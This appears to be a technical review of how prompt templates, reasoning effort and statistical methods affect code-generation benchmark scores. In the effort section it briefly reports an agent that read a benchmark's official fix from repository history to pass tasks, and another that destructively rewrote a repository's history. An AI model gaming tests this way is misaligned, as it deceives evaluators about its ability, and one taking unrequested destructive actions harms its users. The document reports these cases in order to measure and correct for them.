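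| Reasoning | The task, the interface and the answer format, with no advice on how to think | The effort setting and the token limit |

### Older and newer models on the same prompts

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested whether prompting techniques keep their value from one model to its successor. They repeated part of CodePromptEval, the factorial test of prompt elements, on three pairs of models. They dropped three of its 221 tasks because of missing or wrong examples, and later 23 more because at least one reply to each had no usable code, which left 195.

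Every prompt asked for a Python function in one code block. The five techniques were:

- the task alone
- two examples of inputs and outputs
- an instruction to think carefully and explain the answer step by step
- contrastive chain-of-thought, which adds two correct examples and two wrong explanations to the step-by-step instruction
- the step-by-step instruction plus a request to express all reasoning steps in code, adapted from a technique called program-of-thought

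To make the wrong explanations, Rudyk and colleagues took correct ones and shuffled the variables, numbers and function names in them. They ran every prompt three times on each model. Their paper mostly reports relative changes, so this table instead gives the average number of the 195 tasks that each model solved, calculated from their counts:

| Model | Task alone | Examples | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
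|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 88.3 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 90.3 | 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 71.3 |

Examples raised GPT-3.5's count by 10.2% and GPT-4o's by 2.8%. The published change of −7.4 for the GPT pair is the difference between those two gains. It does not mean that GPT-4o scored 7.4 points lower than GPT-3.5 with examples. The benefit shrank from about eight tasks for GPT-3.5 to about two for GPT-4o.

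The benefit of the step-by-step instruction fell most in the Mistral pair, where the older model solved almost seven more tasks with it and the newer one solved three fewer. Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters and the older model has 7 billion, so size could explain the drop just as well as the newer generation could. The GPT pair had little benefit to lose, since GPT-3.5 already solved one fewer task with the instruction.

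In tests by Rudyk and colleagues, examples helped Qwen2.5 but hurt the older Qwen2. Adding examples lowered the number of tasks Qwen2 solved by four and raised Qwen2.5's total by fewer than two. Contrastive prompts lowered Qwen2's total by nearly four and raised Qwen2.5's by nearly five. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the Qwen models continue to benefit substantially from examples.

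Differences of two or three tasks mean little here. The paper has no significance tests, and with the step-by-step instruction Qwen2.5 solved one more task in each of two runs and five fewer in the third. The most consistent result is that contrastive prompts helped five of the six models. Those prompts also contained examples, and none of the five techniques supplied a signature, so the examples may have helped by showing the interface.

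Two features of the design limit what it can show about reasoning. The prompts ask for a function in one code block and also for a step-by-step explanation, without making clear where the explanation should go. The comparison also excluded any task for which even one reply had no usable code, so a prompt that often led to such replies was not penalized for them.

All six models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. To limit memorisation, Rudyk and colleagues chose models whose training data ended before the tasks were published in February 2024. Their study therefore shows how the effects of prompting changed between two generations of models, both of which newer models have since replaced.

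### The same model, 6.5 points lower

GPT-4o was also in the original study by Khojah and colleagues, so its old and new scores can be compared directly. On the same 195 tasks, GPT-4o fell from 47.7% to 42.3% with the task alone, from 51.6% to 43.6% with examples and from 47.2% to 41.0% with the step-by-step instruction. The average drop is 6.5 points, or about 13 tasks. The largest change that any technique made to the average score of any of the six models was smaller, at 5.0 points.

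The choice of tasks can't explain the gap. Restricting the original results to the same 195 tasks changed them by only 0.07 points on average. Both studies also used a temperature of 0.2.

The replication limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which could have cut off long answers. This should lower scores most when the prompt asks for an explanation, but the largest drop came when the prompt included examples. The human-written solutions average 32 lines, which usually fits well within the limit, and the tasks for which a cut-off reply left no usable code had already been removed. The limit may have caused failures on a few tasks, but probably not on 13.

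The drop may also be due to how the model was accessed. Rudyk and colleagues used GPT-4o through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and an intermediary's default settings can differ from those of direct access. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model, because OpenAI released several under the name GPT-4o. The replication's comparison of the two studies gives release dates for some of the Mistral models but lists only "GPT-4o" for both studies. Either explanation fits a drop across all three prompts, but there is no direct evidence for either.

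Rudyk and colleagues don't name a cause for this gap. They attribute their lower scores overall to using different Mistral models and leaving out the signature, but neither can affect GPT-4o on prompts that both studies used. They also argue that the similar ranking of models supports their evaluation software. This is weak evidence, because a fault that lowered every model's score by a similar amount would leave the ranking unchanged. A more informative check would be to run the original study's saved programs through the replication's tests. If 47.7% still passed, the gap would have to come from how the model produced its replies.

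Until someone finds the cause, a published score is a poor baseline for a new prompt. An evaluator who scored GPT-4o at 43.6% with examples and compared that with the original 47.7% for the bare task would conclude that examples lower the score, although they raised it slightly in the replication's own runs.

### Prompts for models that already reason

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on HumanEval. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o solved 90.4% of the problems and o1-mini 93.9%. Chain-of-thought raised these scores to 91.5% and 94.1%, but o1-mini's gain was not significant. In the chain-of-thought test, the researchers gave o1-mini reasoning written by GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not let users extract o1-mini's own.

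More elaborate techniques did better, but not because of how their prompts were worded. In AgentCoder, separate copies of a model write tests and code, and the system runs the tests and returns the errors for another attempt. AgentCoder raised GPT-4o's score to 96.3%. With the same prompts but no test results or further attempts, GPT-4o scored 87.8%, lower than with the plain prompt. The corresponding scores for o1-mini were 95.1% and 89.6%.

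Extra instructions sometimes made o1-mini perform worse. One HumanEval task asks whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair. Only o1-mini with the plain prompt solved it, after 32 reasoning steps. With the prompts from AgentCoder or a similar multi-agent system, o1-mini overlooked special cases. This is a single task, and on average both systems helped o1-mini when they included test results.

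The answer format caused more trouble. Standard software couldn't process nearly 40% of o1-mini's wrong answers with the plain prompt, often because the model had rewritten code that it should have left alone. GPT-4o had no such failures. o1-mini's score of 93.9% means it failed about ten tasks, roughly four of them because of format. If those four programs were otherwise correct, its true score with the plain prompt was around 96.3%, equal to the best result any technique achieved with it.

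Solved examples can also distract a model that reasons without them. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 on the maths problems of GSM8K. They compared the bare problem, the phrase "Let's think step by step", and between one and 16 solved examples from the dataset. The table gives the best result for the examples:

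| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B, tuned for mathematics | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Llama often wrote a final answer and then a justification for it, so it needed the instruction to reason first. The other two models usually reasoned without one. The dataset's examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points, while examples taken from its own correct solutions lowered it by at most two or so. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which an example shows the model how to reason but also distracts it by making it imitate an unfamiliar style.

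The paper's text gives Qwen's best result with solved examples as 83.4%, but its table includes 87.6%, so Qwen lost about one point rather than five. How the researchers extracted answers mattered far more. With one solved example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the software looked for the dataset's own answer notation and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final number. These are small models solving maths problems with single-number answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code.

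*COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt wording on harder programming tasks, giving 50 contest problems to o4-mini at high effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. One prompt asked for an effective solution. The others asked the model to prioritise passing all tests, running efficiently, or both. Each model wrote 64 programs per problem, and the correctness score was the average share of tests passed.

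Across the four wordings, correctness varied by 1.4 points for o4-mini, 1.2 for Gemini and 2.3 for Claude. The efficiency score, the share of large inputs that a program handled in time, varied by 1.6, 1.5 and 3.7 points for the same three models. Claude passed 37.2% of the efficiency tests with each of the two prompts that mentioned speed, and 33.6% and 33.8% with the other two, a pattern that is unlikely to be due to chance.

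Meaden and colleagues suggest that weaker models gain more from explicit guidance. The other two models also had less room to improve, since at least half of their programs already passed every efficiency test. The words that helped Claude gave it information about how its program would be judged, which is closer to a specification than to a change of style.

### Reasoning effort

For a reasoning model, the effort setting can move a coding score more than any of these wordings. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied it for eight models while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. One of their benchmarks was Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent completes 89 tasks in a command-line environment. These are the shares of tasks solved by three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two open-weight models:

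| Model | Off | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5% | – | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

Luna solved 19 more tasks at the highest effort setting tested than at low. Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort but 73 at the next setting up, losing eight and gaining five. Each agent ran only once per task at each setting. In a separate check with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so Sol's small decline is not evidence that more effort made it worse. Inkling did best with reasoning off, so a higher setting does not always give better results.

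Effort also changes what an agent does. On a task to remove sensitive data from a code repository, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort checked its work more but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit the tests required. The run at lower effort passed.

Some of the apparent gain from effort can come from cheating. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix problems in real software projects, a project's history could contain the official fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest setting tested. It solved 27 of 44 tasks at low effort and 34 at the highest. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 26 at both levels. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a real gain of several points, but the original seven-task gain probably did not reflect better programming.

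The harness can also penalise effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, a solution that passed the tests still counted as a failure if the run cost more than $5. Token and time limits can have the same effect.

Other studies suggest that low effort is a poor choice for hard tasks and that gains from higher levels are less certain. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on game development, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 7 of 47 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. When Claude Opus 5.5 analysed particle-physics data in *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), no session at low effort scored more than 11% of an expert's result, and the averages at medium, high and maximum were 36%, 49% and 38%. Each level had only three sessions, and those at medium ranged from 8% to 89%.

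The choice of measure can hide a gain. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on one coding task worth 42 points. Raising effort from high to the next level moved the average score only from 41.0 to 41.8, but the number of runs with a perfect first attempt rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18. Scores also can't show a gain when a model already has full marks. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels on two tasks because it had already solved both completely.

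Developers implement effort differently, so the same level can mean different things in different models. Sun and colleagues note that gpt-oss learned to follow effort words in its instructions, Qwen3 stops reasoning when it reaches a token budget, and Inkling's training penalized each token. Evaluators should therefore test a model on at least two levels, including the highest one they can run, before treating a failure as a limit of the model. Retrying failed tasks at the highest level also raises scores, but it uses the tests to decide which tasks get a second attempt, so the result is no longer pass@1.

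### What still depends on the prompt

*Towards AI-Native Software Engineering (SE 3.0)* (2024) argues that reasoning models such as o1 "simply do not require prompt engineering by construction" and that the added text confuses them. The evidence mostly supports this for prompts that ask a model to think. Such prompts did little to help GPT-4o and o1-mini on code, and COMPASS found only small effects from general wording on two strong models. o1-mini's failures often came instead from replies that did not fit the evaluation software.

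Models can still fail almost every test when the prompt doesn't show the expected output format. Wang and colleagues also asked their two models to translate Python functions into Java. With a plain request, GPT-4o passed 0% of the tests and o1-mini 8.5%, because the models often wrote a whole Java class where the tests expected a single function. One example raised the scores to 77.6% and 80.3% by showing the expected format to models that could already translate. When the models translated Java into Python, the example changed either score by about one point or less.

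A model can't work out by reasoning an arbitrary requirement that the prompt leaves out, such as the two extra arguments of `smallest_missing`. So instructions on how to work are becoming less useful, but a description of what to produce is as useful as before. The effort setting now does some of what "think step by step" used to do, and its effects on some models are much larger.

When a new model arrives, an evaluator can start with the task, the interface and the answer format, then add the old template's other elements one at a time and keep those that raise the score. Both versions of the prompt need fresh runs through the same service with the same settings, because the unexplained gap in GPT-4o's scores was larger than any gain from the techniques.

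## Measuring how far the score moves with the prompt

A model will almost never get the same score in two runs with different templates. The difference may come from the wording or from chance. An evaluator can separate these effects by testing the model on the same tasks with several templates and also measuring how much the score varies when the template stays the same.

Prompt spread is the difference between a model's best and worst scores over a stated set of reasonable prompts. For templates p₁ to p_K, with the rest of the harness h unchanged,

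spread = max S(m, p_k, h) − min S(m, p_k, h).

The measured spread depends on which prompts are included. If one template leaves out a function signature that the tests need, almost any model will show a very large spread.

### Scoring one model with ten templates

The evaluator writes perhaps ten templates and saves them before running any. They should all give the same facts about the task, the interface and the answer format. They should differ in things that another careful evaluator might have done differently, such as the opening sentence, the order of task and instructions, or the marker that ends the code. Templates written after seeing the results don't belong in the set, because people tend to write new ones when a score disappoints them. All the runs should go through the same service at about the same time, since GPT-4o's scores fell by 6.5 points between two studies that used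 the same prompts.

To learn the noise, the evaluator runs one template several times without changing anything. Suppose a model always solves 100 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, never solves 24 and solves the other 40 half the time. If qᵢ is the chance of solving task i and N is the number of tasks, a single run has

expected score = Σqᵢ / N = (100 + 20) / 164 = 73.2%

standard deviation = √(Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / N = √(40 × 0.25) / 164 = 1.9 points.

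Only the 40 uncertain tasks add to the standard deviation. Thureck and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on each HumanEval task in each of five prompt formats, 820 prompts in all. It passed 74% of the prompts every time and 7.4% never. The other 18.6%, about 30 tasks per format, were uncertain, and half of those passed eight or nine times out of ten. The hypothetical model is therefore somewhat noisier than GPT-4o.

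Now suppose that all the templates are equally good for this model and each runs once. Chance alone would produce these results on average:

| Number of templates | Best score above the true 73.2% | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 5.9 points |
| 30 | 3.9 points | 7.9 points |

A spread of six points over ten templates on HumanEval could therefore mean that the wording made no difference at all. The spread also grows with the number of templates, so a figure from 30 templates is not comparable with one from five. The standard deviation across templates doesn't grow in this way, and the evaluator can correct it for noise:

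real variance between templates ≈ observed variance − noise variance.

If the scores from ten templates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.9, the real differences between templates have a standard deviation of about √(3.5² − 1.9²) = 2.9 points.

The mean over the templates also needs an interval, and the bootstrap is a simple way to get one. The software draws 164 tasks at random from the original 164, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten results for each task drawn. It computes the mean, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the means. In the example, the interval is about ±6 points, only slightly narrower than the ±7 for a single template. Running more templates averages out random variation between runs, but it doesn't add tasks, and 164 tasks are a small sample of the functions people might ask for.

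The bootstrap works less well for the range, because resampling adds noise, which widens the range. Reporting the range next to the rerun noise is better. A full report might read: "Ten templates, mean 73.2% (95% interval 67 to 79), range 67.7% to 78.7%, standard deviation between templates 3.5 points, rerun noise 1.9 points."

### Comparing two templates task by task

The difference between two templates' scores is more precise than either score, because both templates are tested on the same tasks and hard tasks lower both scores. The interval of ±6 points is therefore unsuitable for deciding whether one template beats another.

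In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI models on the 164 tasks of HumanEval+, which uses HumanEval's tasks with far more tests. They wrote 27 versions of the prompt by combining three answer formats (free, JSON, XML), three personas (none, a developer, a senior Python developer) and three levels of urgency (none, a request for care, an invented emergency with a threat of job loss).

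GPT-4o mini solved 136 tasks with the emergency text alone. It solved 120 when the prompt asked for JSON, assigned the senior persona and requested care. The published scores and odds ratio imply these counts:

| | Passes with the combined prompt | Fails with the combined prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the emergency text | 114 | 22 |
| Fails with the emergency text | 6 | 22 |

McNemar's test ignores the 136 tasks on which the two prompts agree. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 28 disagreements would be a coin toss. With b and c as the two disagreement counts, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 is

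p = 2 × Σ C(b+c, i) / 2^(b+c), summing over i from 0 to the smaller count,

which is 0.004. A shortcut, (b − c)² / (b + c), gives 256 / 28 = 9.1, and values above 3.84 correspond to p below 0.05. The shortcut is unreliable for small counts, and *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes evaluation software, switches to the exact formula when fewer than ten items disagree. A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would give p = 0.03. The paired test is more sensitive because, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, puts it, pairing controls for the difficulty of the items.

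The p-value of 0.004 is still too low, because Jadhav and colleagues chose which prompts to compare after seeing the scores. They compared the best of six prompts that had one added element with the worst of eight that had three, which is one of 48 possible pairs. Multiplying the p-value by 48, a rough and cautious correction, gives 0.18. For GPT-4o, the best and worst of all 27 prompts gave different results on 29 tasks, with the best prompt ahead on 25 and the worst on 4. Even after multiplying by the 351 possible pairs, p is about 0.04, so the wording very probably did matter for that model.

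The invented model would disagree with itself on 20 tasks, on average, between two runs of the same template, so evidence of a difference between templates has to come from how unevenly the disagreements split. With 20 disagreements, the split must be at least 15 to 5 for p to drop below 0.05, which is a difference of ten tasks, or 6.1 points. To detect smaller effects on a benchmark of this size, the evaluator has to run each template several times and compare pass rates task by task. This can be done with a permutation test, which swaps the two templates' results at random for each task, many times over, and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one.

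### Why the winning template scores too high

An evaluator who runs ten equally good templates and publishes the best score will report about 76.1% for the model whose true score is 73.2%. This happens even when each run is done properly, because the template with the highest score is more likely to have had a lucky run.

Choosing a prompt and scoring it on the same data biases the score, even when the model isn't trained on that data, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

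Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the error. Let s be the standard deviation of the real differences between K templates and e the noise in each score. The share of the visible variation that is real is r = s² / (s² + e²), and the winner's score is on average too high by

(1 − r) × √(s² + e²) × κ_K,

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for 16. With equally good templates, s and r are zero and the formula gives 1.9 × 1.54, the three points above. If the real differences were as large as the noise, the winner would stand 4.2 points above the average template, and half of that lead would be luck.

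An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the template on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. For example, the evaluator could split the 164 tasks at random into two halves of 82. On the first half, the noise is 2.7 points per run, and the best of ten equally good templates would average about 77.4%. On the second half, that template would average 73.2%, because its luck on the first half doesn't carry over. The reported score is noisier, though, because it uses only half the tasks.

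Rerunning the winning template on the tasks used to select it is a weaker check than scoring it on unused tasks. A rerun corrects for luck in the first run, but the template may also suit those particular tasks by chance, and a rerun won't detect that. To claim an improvement over an old template, the evaluator needs to score both templates on the unused tasks.

With a small benchmark, the evaluator can split the tasks many times and average the results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* with a method called SIREN, which starts from a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of tasks that were not used to write them. In each split, one part of the pool sets weights on the prompts and the other part scores them. Different splits may favour different prompts, so the result describes the whole procedure of choosing a prompt and then using it. The weights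 in their main experiments are proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt at 76% gets only 6% more weight than one at 70%. The result is therefore close to the average of the shortlist. A sharper rule would put more weight on the best-scoring prompt.

Selection bias grows when a program searches for prompts automatically. In Hu and Tang's experiments, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank queries and solving maths problems. In each round, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new versions. The program kept the best if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection tasks. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, measured on 600 tasks the search never used. After 11 to 20 rounds, the selection score was 13.6 points too high with 16 selection tasks, 7.2 with 64 and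 1.7 with 256. HumanEval's 164 tasks fall between the last two sizes, although these experiments included no code. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't reliably produce better final prompts. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused tasks removed the bias on average, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about six points.

### Spreads on question answering

The best-known early measurement is FormatSpread, by Sclar and colleagues (2023). They varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, according to Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

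Many tests put solved examples before the question, with a separator between them. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 characters as the separator. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the choice of character changed the score by up to 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Any of the three models could rank first, depending on the character. Size didn't help much, since the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama still varied by up to 16.1 points.

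GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with a question mark, a spread of 45.6 points. Its average over the 30 characters was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark was an extreme outlier. The spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so a single outlier can inflate it. The same characters moved the open models' scores by only 1.8 to 10.5 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles. Adding a line that named the separator raised average accuracy on all three tests by 1.5 to 27.9 points.

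Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions into five wrappers: a plain request, JSON, named fields, named fields between markers, and reasoning followed by an answer. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven question-answering tasks five times per wrapper, for 140,000 outputs. The index is a model's prompt spread on one task. Averaged over the tasks, it was 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B, 22.1 for Mistral 7B, 55.4 for Gemma 2 9B and 76.3 for Phi-4.

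Most of this happened because the software could not read the answers. With the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence, the software could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Removing the fence first might have made many of them readable. Replies were also limited to 24 tokens, which leaves almost no room for the reasoning that one wrapper requested. Mehta's figures are useful for judging how often a careless setup can ruin a score, but they are a poor measure of how much the models' ability to answer depends on the wrapper.

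*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard prompts of HELM, a public evaluation framework from Stanford, with four alternatives. Two of them came from programs that used separate data to search for good instructions or examples. Across six models and seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and medicine, each model's best prompt beat the standard one by 6 percentage points on average. Picking the best of four on the test questions adds only a little bias here, because simply asking for step-by-step reasoning already gained 5.7 points. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the models reason, which changes more than the wording.

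Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from three points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3-mini to 2.2 ahead, but this change is less convincing because each score had an uncertainty of about three points.

None of these studies included a coding task.

### Spreads on code

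Jadhav and colleagues' 27 prompts produced these pass@1 scores on HumanEval+:

| Model | Task alone | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 6.1 |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% | 31.7 |

The study ran each prompt only once per task, so it didn't measure how much scores vary when the prompt stays the same. GPT-4.1's ten-task spread is about what 27 equally good prompts would produce if the model had a 50% chance of solving each of 25 tasks and its results on the rest never changed. GPT-4o mini's 24-task spread is far too large to explain this way.

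o3-mini scored lowest when the prompt contained only the task, and any added element raised it to at least 77%. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a required format complements the model's hidden reasoning. Trouble extracting the code from free-form replies would explain the pattern at least as well, and their software recorded which extraction method it used for each reply, so they could check.

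Their main claim is that prompt elements can be harmless one at a time and harmful together. They predict the score of a combination by adding the separate gains to the score for the bare task:

prediction = S(format) + S(persona) + S(urgency) − 2 × S(task alone).

For GPT-4o mini with JSON, the senior persona and a request for care, the predicted score was 85.4% and the real score 73.2%, a shortfall of 12.2 points. But the bare task scored 73.8%, so the combination solved only one task fewer than the plain prompt. The gains that the elements had brought separately disappeared when they were combined. XML with the senior persona and the emergency text also counts as a shortfall, although its 84.8% was the highest of the 27 scores. The formula also subtracts the bare score twice, so if that one run was unlucky by three tasks, all eight predictions for the model are six tasks too high. A few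 reruns of the bare prompt would have shown how much of the effect remains. Either way, finding out how a prompt with several elements performs requires testing that prompt.

The other evidence on code comes from diffusion language models. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models*, asked whether techniques that fill in several blanks at once are as accurate as filling in one at a time, which is slower. They used three templates for HumanEval and three for MBPP. For HumanEval, the first was the task alone, and the other two added a line that addressed the model as a Python coding assistant and told it to complete the function or to follow the docstring. These are HumanEval scores for LLaDA-8B-Instruct:

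| Technique | Task alone | "Complete the function" | "Follow the docstring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blank at a time | 35.4% | 29.9% | 33.5% |
| Fast-dLLM | 35.4% | 32.9% | 31.7% |
| dKV-Cache-Decode | 23.8% | 20.7% | 26.2% |

For the slow technique, the spread was 5.5 points, or nine tasks, and on MBPP it was 3.6. A newer version of the model had spreads of 4.9 and 1.8 points. An evaluator who used only the second template would conclude that Fast-dLLM is both faster and better, and one who used only the third would conclude the opposite. Those differences are only five and three tasks, so neither is strong evidence. dKV-Cache-Decode scored clearly lower with every template. Answers were limited to 128 tokens, which probably cut off some longer programs and lowered all the scores.

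Zhang and colleagues also measured something close to rerun noise on the maths problems of GSM8K. Eight templates that differed by a few characters, such as a stray dollar sign at the start, moved the slow technique's score by 1.1 points. Running the same templates on another type of graphics processor moved single scores by up to 0.8 points, so the stray characters mattered about as much as the choice of hardware. Eight templates with the same meaning but different wording had scores that spread over 10.3 points. The best template warned the model in capital letters to end with the answer line, and the worst was a casual request for help.

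### Why some studies find large spreads and others small ones

Strict answer matching explains many of the largest reported swings in score. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates on six question-answering benchmarks, none of which involved code. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when it was scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation; 1.7 would fit.) The second method also made the rankings of the four open models much more consistent across templates, raising their average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

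A judge model is not essential. On a set of competition maths problems, careful rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's. Coding tests run the program, so any correct function passes however it is written. But the step that extracts the code from the response can still be too strict, as seems to have happened with o3-mini's 59.8%.

The spread also depends on the model, and not only on its size. GPT-4.1 mini had half the spread of the larger GPT-4o, and OpenAI trained the GPT-4.1 models specifically to follow instructions. Scores near the top of a benchmark also have little room to move. Meaden and colleagues' contest problems left more room, and their many programs per problem kept the noise low, yet general wording changes moved correctness by at most 2.3 points.

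Small test sets increase the spread, as the invented model shows, and so do long lists of templates. A study with 30 unusual separators, small models and a rigid scoring rule can therefore report a spread of 30 points, while one with four sensible wordings, strong models and thousands of programs reports two. Both can be correct about what they measured. The second is the better guide for an evaluator with a current model, a stated interface and working extraction.

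Results on individual tasks can vary a lot between templates even when the average score varies little. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, some templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one, even though average accuracy barely changed. Sadrieh tested language tasks, not code, and attributes 54% of the variation on individual examples to the particular pairing of template and example. Sadrieh also found that a single template is rarely the best or worst for every example.

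An evaluator who keeps the results for every task and template can find the tasks that a model solves on every rerun with one template but never with the other nine.

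## Looking for ability that prompts do not reach

The model will fail some tasks with all ten templates on every rerun. Stopping there is risky when the evaluator wants to rule out a dangerous ability, because an attacker can spend weeks on the prompt, generate thousands of programs and keep the one that works, connect the model to tools, or train it further if its weights are public.

Testing a model with ten templates can easily miss an ability. In 2021, Codex had a 0.005 chance of solving HumanEval's string-decoding task on each attempt. Ten templates that each produced one program would all have failed 95% of the time (0.995¹⁰ = 0.951), while 1,000 attempts would almost certainly have produced a correct program.

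Each step in this table generally costs more than the one above it:

| Step | What the evaluator adds | Main cost | Another reason the score may rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Clearer tasks, solved examples, a request to reason | Days of staff time | The new text gives away part of the solution |
| More samples | Hundreds or thousands of programs per task, and a test that picks one | Computing | The tests that pick the program also score it |
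| Tools and feedback | A command line, results of test runs, a larger token budget | Millions of tokens per task, and work on the harness | The agent finds the answers instead of working them out |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on good solutions or on test results | Access to training, and good solutions to train on | The training teaches a new skill |

A gain counts as hidden ability only if the evaluator can rule out the explanation in the last column.

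### Thousands of programs per puzzle

The ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles showed in 2024 how much prompts and samples can add. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-4o scored 5% on them. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) used the same model to solve 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles, with three guesses allowed per puzzle. The 5% may come from a different set of puzzles, but that is unlikely to explain most of the tenfold gap.

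For each puzzle, GPT-4o received a prompt of about 30,000 tokens containing the grids as images and text, along with solved puzzles whose step-by-step reasoning Greenblatt had written by hand. The model reasoned about the rule and then wrote a Python program for it, about 5,000 times. The software ran every program on the puzzle's example pairs. GPT-4o then received the output of the 12 most promising programs and tried to repair them, which gave about 3,000 more programs. Finally, the software took a majority vote among the programs that reproduced all the examples.

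| Setup | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompt versions together | 5,120 | 37% |
| The same, with repairs | About 8,000 | 50% |

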